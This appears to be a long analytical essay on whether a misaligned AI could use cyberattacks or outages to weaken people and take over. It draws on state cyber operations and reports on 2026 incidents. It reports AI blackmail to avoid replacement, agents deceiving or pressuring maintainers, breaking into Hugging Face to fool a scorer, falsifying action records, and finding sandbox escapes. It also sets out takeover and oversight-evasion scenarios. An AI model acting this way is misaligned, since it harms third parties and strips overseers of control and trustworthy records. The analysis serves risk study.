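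Russia also struggled to keep up its cyberattacks. Microsoft counted 22 Ukrainian organisations that suffered destructive attacks in the first week of the war. Over the next five weeks it found about three attacks a week, and by mid-April only one. Bateman thinks Russia could sustain a useful pace of cyberattacks for weeks at most. He also concludes that physical weapons seem to have done many times more damage than cyberattacks to almost every kind of target.

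Some officials consider this too dismissive. In April 2022 two NATO intelligence officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, called cyber operations Russia's biggest military success of the war so far, although they agreed that no single kind of operation decides a war. Bateman also warns that Russia's failure to take Kyiv does not show the Viasat attack was useless. It may have helped Russian troops in early battles that did not settle the campaign.

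An AI might be able to sustain attacks for longer than Russia did. Bateman attributes Russia's difficulties partly to a shortage of capacity, which thousands of copies of an AI might not face. But the copies would still need something to take advantage of the disruption, as the Russian army was meant to, and even that army did not achieve its goals while Ukrainian communications were down.

### The power cut in Caracas

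The American raid on Caracas fits the duration condition much better. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Breaking Defense's *150 aircraft, cyber effects and ‘overwhelming force’* (2026) includes a timeline from General Dan Caine, America's most senior military officer. The helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 am Eastern time and were back over the sea with him by 3:29, less than two and a half hours later.

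Parts of Caracas lost power that night. President Trump said the lights were off "due to a certain expertise that we have", and many early reports took him to mean a cyberattack. Caine said that US Cyber Command was one of several agencies that helped create a path for the raid. Rudd, who leads the command, told senators that it had integrated cyber effects and intelligence with the mission (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). This confirms that cyber operations played some part in the raid, but not that they caused the power cut.

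There is evidence for both a cyberattack and physical damage as the cause of the Caracas outage. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) quotes former officials and security experts who thought the outage looked like a military cyber operation. SecurityWeek summarises a New York Times report that American hackers were able to turn off the city's power and restore it within minutes. But CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports that neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed this. It also describes physical damage to at least three electrical substations, which experts said could explain the outages without any cyberattack. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, also recorded a military attack on several substations.

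Both explanations could be partly right, with a cyberattack causing the shorter outages and physical damage the longer ones. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer, told CyberScoop that power returned within minutes in a few areas and after a couple of hours in others. The New York Times reported that some neighbourhoods near the military base where US forces captured Maduro had no power for up to 36 hours. Nobody has shown that most of the city lost power.

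It is also unclear whether the raid needed a power cut. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that the mission depended on disabling Venezuela's air defences, which jamming or bombing could have done without cutting the power. Venezuela's electricity grid was an unusually easy target because it had been failing for years.

The power cut could still have helped, because the raid was short. A two-hour outage would have covered most of the time the helicopters were in the city. Bateman mentions a similar case from 2007, when Israel disrupted Syrian air defences while its jets destroyed a secret nuclear site. Both operations were quick, and the defenders could not free Maduro or restore the nuclear site by repairing their systems.

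But the United States did far more than cut the power. The raid used more than 150 aircraft from 20 bases, and American intelligence agencies had studied Maduro closely enough to know the names of his pets. Even then, it captured only Maduro, and RUSI noted soon afterwards that Venezuela's government was still in place and that Washington was dealing with his vice president. An AI that copied this raid successfully would still be a long way from a takeover.

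### Volt Typhoon

An attacker can also gain access to a target and wait to disrupt it until its other forces are ready. American officials say the hacking group Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state, which China denies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) says the group is seeking access to critical infrastructure networks so that it can carry out disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict with the United States.

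Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told Congress that such preparations would let China disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), said China would set a "pretty high bar" for using this access and gave an invasion of Taiwan as an example of what would meet it (Government Executive, 2024). Such patience fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which waiting is the better choice for a capability that lasts if it stays hidden.

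In an invasion of Taiwan, the follow-on force would be China's army and navy. An attack on American ports and railways would help them if it delayed US forces until Chinese troops were secure on the island. That would probably take weeks or longer, and nobody knows whether the disruption would last that long. The United States could also send ships and aircraft already in the region, so damage to American infrastructure might delay only part of its response.

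An attacker who holds access in reserve risks having defenders find it before it is used. Kristina Walter, an NSA official, told a conference that the hackers had wanted to stay hidden for a very long time and that "they really failed", according to The Record. But Sutton warned in testimony that Chinese groups persist even after discovery. A misaligned AI that hid in a power company's network for a year while it waited for robots would take the same risk, and would lose more than the hackers would if somebody traced the intrusion back to it.

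In all these cases, a state already had or was building a force that could fight without the cyberattack. Sutton says cyber operations can "create windows of opportunity for the Joint Force to exploit". Gartzke similarly argues in his Belfer Center brief that temporary damage needs a follow-up.

### What follow-on force could an AI have?

Hiring people may be the quickest way for an AI to acquire a force. Shulman told Patel that an AI could steal money and use it to recruit people online, including criminals, without revealing who they were working for. A small team could enter a building or move some equipment within hours, so even a short outage might protect the team. Shulman doubts that such a force could grow large, because stealing tens of billions of dollars would not build a national army. The AI also couldn't easily pay its team if it had just stopped the country's bank transfers.

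A friendly government could provide an army, but it would decide when to attack, and its soldiers would hold whatever they captured. The AI would have power only as long as the government followed its wishes, and the outage it caused would mainly benefit the government.

Robots controlled by the AI would not have this problem. But an AI that starts without robots has to get robot factories built, which takes far longer than any outage in these cases lasted. The robots would have to be ready before the disruption began, so people would probably have helped build them while they still trusted the AI.

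The AI might instead subvert weapons that a military already had. This could take effect within hours, while officers were still trying to understand why their orders were failing. But the weapons would soon need fuel, ammunition and repairs, which people provide in most armed forces. Officers might also be able to ground or disconnect the weapons. Subversion would be much more dangerous if robots did most of the supply work.

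Shulman thinks a country one or two years ahead of its rivals in AI could hold back from building robot armies that might overthrow it, but might take the risk if its rivals were close behind. He adds that a country with a large robot industry could produce military equipment quickly, so an AI might not have to wait long for that equipment once the industry existed.

An AI that had subverted a large automated military would probably have the best reason to cause an outage. Like the American forces in Caracas, it would already be strong and might need its opponents confused for only a few hours. The outage could stop the remaining human units from coordinating while the AI disabled them. But an AI with that much force might win anyway, so the outage would improve its chances without being the main reason it won.

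Finally, the AI might need no force outside the computers it runs on. Shulman suggests that it could take over the programs that restrict it, perhaps in less than an hour. An outage would help if it kept people away without stopping the AI's own machines. Once the outage ended, the developers could still cut the building's power, unless they failed to notice the takeover or the AI had used the time to spread elsewhere.

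### The AI needs electricity too

A blackout would weaken the people defending against the AI, but it could also shut down the AI. Large data centres have backup generators, often with enough fuel for a day or two, after which they need deliveries. Military headquarters also have generators, and the army would probably get diesel before an AI company did. A three-day blackout could therefore leave the AI without power while the defenders were still working.

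An outage can also slow an AI's own project, even if the AI itself keeps running. Suppose an AI needs 300 more days to finish a hidden factory, and investigators would find it in 310 days. If a blackout delays both by ten days, the AI still finishes ten days before the investigators find the factory, so it has gained nothing. If the blackout delays construction by 20 days, because suppliers need time to restart, and the investigation by only five, the investigators find the factory after 315 days, five days before the AI would have finished it.

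The same problem applies to chips and networks. An AI that stopped chip production would delay its own new computers as well as the defenders'. If it cut off a country's internet, its copies there might be unable to communicate with each other or with the people they had hired. Damaging the chip industry would make more sense for an AI that already had enough computers and wanted to keep rivals from getting more.

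The AI could try to harm only the systems its opponents used, for example by cutting off a security agency's communications while leaving the surrounding city alone. This would require detailed knowledge of the agency's and the city's networks, and the effects might still spread. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from a NATO-accredited research centre, records that the attack on the satellite network also affected 5,800 wind turbines in Germany for several weeks. Russia could tolerate that mistake because its army did not depend on German wind power, but an AI might depend on the equipment it damaged by accident.

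An AI with copies in several countries would be less vulnerable to a blackout in one of them, as long as the other countries kept supplying it. Having its own power stations and repair robots would also protect it. But an AI that independent of people would already have much of what the disruption was meant to help it gain.

### A disaster that makes people rely on the AI

An AI might instead weaken people with a disaster that makes them ask for its help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell such a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and runs it overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable also uses the time to plan its escape from the company's control.

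Sable later runs copies of itself on computers outside the company, steals money and gets people to work for it. It still depends on human industry, so it needs to keep enough people alive to run it. Sable therefore arranges the release of a virus that causes little illness at first and later gives people cancer. Nobody knows that an AI is responsible. Because AI offers the best hope of treatment, people give AI more computing power, and robots replace workers who have died or become too ill. Sable eventually becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs humans, who die as it uses the Earth for its own purposes.

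The story avoids most of the problems with a blackout. The disease weakens people for years, long enough to build factories. Sable needs no army to follow up, because people hand over the computers and robots. Even if officials became suspicious, switching off the AI could mean losing the treatments that kept millions of people alive. Sable would have much of the protection that Shulman's AIs get from threatening mass death, without making a threat or admitting it was hostile.

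Sable's plan would work only if the disaster stayed unexplained for years, even though many scientists would have every reason to look for its origin. The treatments would also have to depend on Sable, because if another AI or a human laboratory could produce them, governments could switch Sable off without abandoning the patients. The disease would also kill engineers and electricians, so Sable would need robots to replace them faster than they died.

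Critics have mostly objected to an earlier part of the story, Sable's sudden gain in capability. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, complained in his 2025 review of the book that the plot relies on an invented technical advance to explain this gain. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier argued that the book's case assumes a very rapid jump in AI abilities, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to defend that assumption. If abilities grew more gradually, developers might catch weaker AIs attempting similar plans and learn from them. Other AIs of similar strength might also be available to investigate and treat the disease.

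Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one illustration and expect a real superhuman AI to find a better plan than they can. Patel similarly argued to Shulman that you can be confident a very strong chess program will beat you without knowing its moves. Shulman replied that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to outline roughly how it could happen. We can at least say that strong chess players gradually improve their position and later use that advantage to capture pieces.

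Shulman's reply is a good reason to write stories like Sable's, but the chess argument makes it harder to rely on their details. If a superhuman AI would find a better plan than any we can imagine, the fact that an imagined plan includes a disaster is weak evidence that the AI would choose to cause one.

An AI that could design treatments for a new cancer could probably also treat existing cancers, which already kill about ten million people a year. Offering those treatments would give people a reason to rely on the AI and leave no crime for investigators to discover. Causing a disaster might make people hand over power sooner, but that would matter mainly to an AI that expected to be replaced or caught before people came to depend on it.

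## What have AI systems done so far with threats and unauthorized attacks?

No AI system in the public record has attempted anything like Sable's plan. But AI models have blackmailed fictional employees in tests, and in 2026 AI agents pressured real people and broke into a real company's computers. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or an email account.

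### Blackmail in simulated companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its experiments on "agentic misalignment" in June 2025. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) explains that the researchers put models in simulated companies and gave them control of an email account. In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails implying that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

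According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own. Anthropic's later post *Teaching Claude why* puts the blackmail rate for Opus 4 at up to 96 percent.

The main criticism is that the researchers forced the choice, because the models turned to harmful acts when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goal. Scott Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recalls that Anthropic itself called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. One of his readers called the experiments advertisements disguised as research, arguing that they make the models seem more capable than they are, and complained that the researchers had given the models easy access to everything they needed to misbehave.

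The criticism is fair if someone takes the 96 percent as a forecast, because it is the rate of blackmail among models that already face shutdown, have no good alternative and have a secret to use. If one deployment in a million put a model in that position, a 96 percent rate would produce about one blackmail attempt per million deployments. But an AI that faces shutdown and has no good alternative also has the most reason to try extortion, so its behaviour matters even if such cases are rare.

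A bigger limitation is that the experiments measured only whether a model made a threat, not whether a real engineer would give in. The model had some advantages over an AI that threatens a payment outage, because its demand was simple and the engineer would know who was making the threat and could see that the model was able to send the email. But the model would still have the information about the affair after the engineer complied, so it could repeat the threat. The engineer could also ask a colleague to switch the model off.

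Anthropic says that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on this test, meaning that it never resorts to blackmail. This is progress, but the test is now famous, and training a model on similar scenarios can improve its score without changing what it does in unfamiliar ones.

In a 2026 follow-up, researchers at Anthropic looked for other failures in simulated deployments. They found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. None of these involves a threat, and an AI that wanted to keep its developer's trust would find them more useful than blackmail.

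### The matplotlib agent

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free graph-drawing library that people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved. The agent then published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had searched the internet for his personal information, and it presented invented details as facts.

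Shambaugh describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He calls the attack ineffectual but thinks it would work today against the right person. The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

The post was closer to punishment than to extortion. The agent had already done the harm by the time Shambaugh read about it, and the passages he quotes contain no offer to take the post down if he changed his mind, so he had little to gain by giving in. The agent would have had more leverage if it had privately shown him a draft and set a deadline. Shambaugh worries about threats of that kind, and asks how many people would send $10,000 to a stranger to keep an affair secret, or even to prevent a false accusation.

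It is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. Its anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports his claim that he neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, which is hard to check because he is anonymous. 404 Media argues that people are overhyping such agents, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where much of the activity clearly came from humans. If the operator is telling the truth, the agent retaliated against a real person without being told to.

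The agent also lost very little by attacking openly. Everyone knew at once which agent had written the post, but no AI company could switch it off. Shambaugh points out that such agents run on free software installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Exposure would be a much greater risk for an AI running on its developer's servers.

In 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and extort its owners. The criminal chose extortion and stood to collect the money. The case shows that AI can make an extortionist more productive, but it is not evidence that a misaligned AI would choose extortion for itself, because the AI was serving its user's goal.

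### Fake identities in a British test

In July 2026 another agent tried to pressure a software maintainer, this time during a government test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

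Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single long effort by one agent.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

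The agent did not threaten the maintainer, who could therefore refuse without expecting retaliation. It was posing as a group of ordinary, helpful programmers and would have gained nothing by frightening anyone.

AISI says the agent was trying to solve its assigned challenge, and that nobody told it to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. This resembles the forced choice in the blackmail experiments, but the mistake explains only some of the behaviour, because agents did similar things when they had the instructions they needed.

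It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes. The challenge took place on a simulated network, so the agent might have taken the maintainer for part of the simulation. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking.

### The attack on Hugging Face

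The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

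About 95 percent of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

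Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. A month before this investigation appeared, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for answers to the test. The two motives overlap, since 97 of the 100 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records.

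Hundreds of agents broke into a company because they were wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI did not use a scorer that read the agents' records, so the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. An AI can attack because it has misjudged its situation, as the Japanese commanders did in 1941, so defenders cannot rely on an attack being irrational to protect them.

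The agents did not set out to disrupt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that could have restarted or deleted some of Hugging Face's machines but held back on ethical grounds, though it kept using its stolen access. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Such ethical concerns rarely made much difference. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90 percent of those active on the message board at the time joined in.

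The agents also made sacrifices for one another. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information that only other agents could use, and several crashed their own runs in the process. One reluctant agent agreed to go ahead after another argued that the result would "save hundreds". This gives some support to Shulman's view that an AI may not care much about losing one copy. A group of agents like this could risk exposing a few members as a diversion, but the investigators report no case of this.

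These findings warrant caution because the three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they say they did not have time to inspect its classification of motives carefully. They also did not investigate the question that matters most for takeover, which is whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

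### How long discovery took

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not know at the time who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a separate burst of agent activity inside OpenAI's network set off an alert. The next day OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

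The table compares the attack on Hugging Face with four other incidents from 2026:

| Incident | When it began | How people found out | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over an internal OpenAI software server | 26 June | An alert on 27 June did not stop the test. An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to find the takeover on 5 July. | 9 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. | 2 days for the victim, 9 for the developer |
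| Unauthorised actions in AISI's test | 25 July | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August. | More than 6 weeks |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | April | Anthropic disclosed them in July. | At least 2 months until disclosure |

The first three incidents were fairly easy to notice. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, AISI's monitoring picked up suspicious traffic, and the agents on OpenAI's server made so many requests that it stopped working. People took much longer to discover the other two, which seem to have caused nothing as noticeable.

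Five cases are weak evidence that quiet incidents take longer to discover. If loudness had no effect on the speed of discovery, the two quiet incidents would still be the slowest of the five one time in ten. It is also easy to call an incident quiet after learning that nobody noticed it. The organisations had different monitoring, and the date in Anthropic's case is when it told the public, which may be later than when it found out.

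The table also leaves out undiscovered attacks. If those were mostly quiet, the real difference is larger than it appears here. But a loud incident can lead people to find quiet ones. AISI responded to its own incident by auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. An AI that causes a disruption could therefore expose other AIs that had stayed hidden.

The outage at OpenAI allows a better comparison, because the agents and the server were the same before and after it. On 27 June, the day after the agents gained control of the server, a security tool detected unusual activity. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop the run. The agents kept their access for another week. Then the server failed, and within a day OpenAI had found the takeover, taken the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

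Gartzke's objection fits this episode well. The agents did not intend the disruption, gained nothing from it, and lost the access they had built up because of it. But the setback was brief. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July with a fresh copy of the server, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages. The managers responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand that the agents were cooperating.

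Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents began leaving notes for each other. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw some of this activity and some unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Developers may notice an AI's behaviour and still let it continue because they mistake it for a technical fault or ordinary cheating on a test. An outage is harder to ignore because somebody has to repair it.

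### What the agents were after

The AIs in these cases did not use disruption for any of the four purposes. The outage at OpenAI was an accident, and nobody has reported an agent causing damage for its own sake.

The blackmail experiments come closest to leverage, but the models threatened to reveal a fictional person's secret rather than to cause an outage. The experiments show that some models from 2025 would make a threat when they had no other way to avoid replacement, but they did not test whether a government would give in to one. The matplotlib agent put pressure on a real person, but it gave him no reason to think that accepting the code would help him.

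There is no example of a diversion either. The AISI agent tried to avoid attention by making its earlier activity look innocent, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack often tried to get past automated security checks. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from humans. An agent that has not thought about which people might catch it is unlikely to plan an outage to distract them.

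The agents did try to weaken one kind of oversight, the record of their own actions. At least 20 percent of those in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in falsifying it, and about 7 percent managed to do so in small tests. They were trying to fool a scorer they imagined, and the investigators found no sign that they were trying to mislead people. But developers rely on the same records to find out what an AI has done. A misaligned AI that could reliably falsify them would weaken the people defending against it for much longer than a power cut would, and without raising an alarm.

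These agents were trying to pass a test or get code accepted, and none is known to have sought lasting power, so their conduct is weak evidence about what an AI attempting a takeover would do. It does show one practical reason an AI might avoid disruption even after breaking into a system. The agents at Hugging Face were searching its computers for information, and they could continue only while those computers kept running and the company had not noticed them.

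## How would governments and companies respond?

Exposure harms a misaligned AI only if somebody then stops it. People would have to agree that an AI was responsible and be willing and able to act against it. Hugging Face, for example, shut the agents out of its systems within two days, but it could not switch them off, because they were running on OpenAI's computers.

### Responding before anyone knows who attacked

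In 2025 RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency about a much worse attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior members of the US National Security Council and deciding what to recommend to the president.

The game starts after a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories.

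The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and tried to head off further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately, to lock down networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

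If an AI made its attack look Chinese, the United States might turn against the country whose help it most needed. The deception would have to last just until the two governments were too hostile to work together, which could take only days. The false trail in the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics was not publicly exposed for weeks.

The players also worried about further attacks, and the less they knew about what was coming, the more they favoured aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. This supports the exposure objection, since a frightening attack seems to make officials more willing to shut things down.

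In all four runs, the players wanted to switch off the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were vulnerable, and had no ready way to coordinate with the companies that made and operated them, some of which were foreign. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into the machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as far as the scenario described.

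In every run, at least some players wanted to use AI to defend against AI. That could help, but a defending AI with the same weights or training methods as the attacker might also have the attacker's goals.

Four runs can show what worries officials, but they are too few to estimate how often officials would make a particular choice. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also wrote both halves of the story in advance, so some of the players' pessimism comes from a script in which nothing they decided in the first half could stop the agents from spreading.

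The AI in the exercise made no demands and never communicated with the players, so the exercise did not test extortion. The players were left asking what the AI wanted and how they might talk to it. To extort something from them, an AI would have had to state its demands and give them a way to reply, and they would have had to decide whether to believe it.

Officials may hesitate even when they know which AI is involved. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals carry out large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government has funded and publicly supported.

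The officials had not agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting their own failure and damaging a company they considered strategically important. FlowGPT is a tool used by criminals, not a misaligned AI, but a misaligned AI would benefit from the same reluctance to act.

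### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do, quickly and alone, against an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer, who also worked on Robot Insurgency, assumes something close to the worst case, in which the AI can survive without human maintenance and threatens people on a large scale. He examines three options:

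| Option | Intended effect | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics and power supplies the AI uses | Enormous damage to people's own electricity, computers and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Buildings protect many computers, and nobody can be sure of the effect without trying it |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI's copies can no longer spread or coordinate | Disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces | The internet has few central points of failure, and a capable AI might find other routes |
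| Releasing other AIs against it | They compete with it for computing power or remove it from infected machines | They might cause unintended damage or escape control themselves | The restrictions that keep them safe could also make them too weak |

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse looks like the least attractive option. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for a first strike. If the AI had protected robots or backups, the pulse might do more harm to the people fighting it than to the AI.

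Shutting down the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organise this without the internet. Vermeer thinks using other AIs against it is more likely to work, partly because they could have whole data centres to themselves while the rogue AI had to find computing power where it could. But he calls the idea highly speculative, and concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with partners before a crisis.

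The nuclear and internet options would also cause more disruption than most attacks an AI might threaten. An AI that wanted to weaken its opponents could try to frighten them into damaging their own infrastructure. Banco de Chile did something similar on a small scale when it disconnected its own computers.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. These measures matter most here, because a weak AI that still depends on a few large server farms has the best reason to try cheap disruption. Cutting the power might be enough to stop it if officials acted before it spread. The assumption that exposed attackers are stopped is therefore most reasonable early on, and much weaker once copies are running in many places.

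### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI restricted or paused work on its most advanced models several times in 2026, for different reasons. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company had paused any internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI did this because its tests could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

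In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible abilities as its two reasons for strengthening its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer.

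OpenAI began another pause in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found several, including routes to the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

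The repairs may not have been complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified that claim.

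An 11-day pause would be a fairly small penalty for a misaligned AI. In the simple model of when to attack, the loss from exposure, L, is low if a developer repairs the restricted environment and then resumes training. The repairs would still make it less likely that any remaining weakness will last. A company that found evidence of a takeover attempt might respond much more harshly.

The US government left most of the response to the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the decision to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

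The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. But *Trump's AI Accord* (Mondaq) notes that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervision. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and would aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027.

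The accord covers models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways, as the agents had done. But it also covers biological and chemical threats, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) links it to rising concerns about AI safety in general. The law firm also notes that a new federal task force is due to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI.

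The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that pressure from some federal agencies increased after the breaches, and cites this investigation as an example. However, Axios reported in September that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

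The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, much like the one the RAND players had asked for. In 2024, Chinese officials had treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But in May 2026, before the summer's attacks, officials considered reviving talks because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

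By September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had named uncontrolled agents among the risks that the US-China channel for "superintelligence" incidents should cover, the news site Arab48 reported in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). According to the same article, Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI development but said the authorities could step in if necessary.

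The planned US-China alert channel for AI incidents was still unfinished in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. If an attack appeared to come from China, Beijing could use a working channel to deny it quickly, but Washington would still need evidence to believe the denial.

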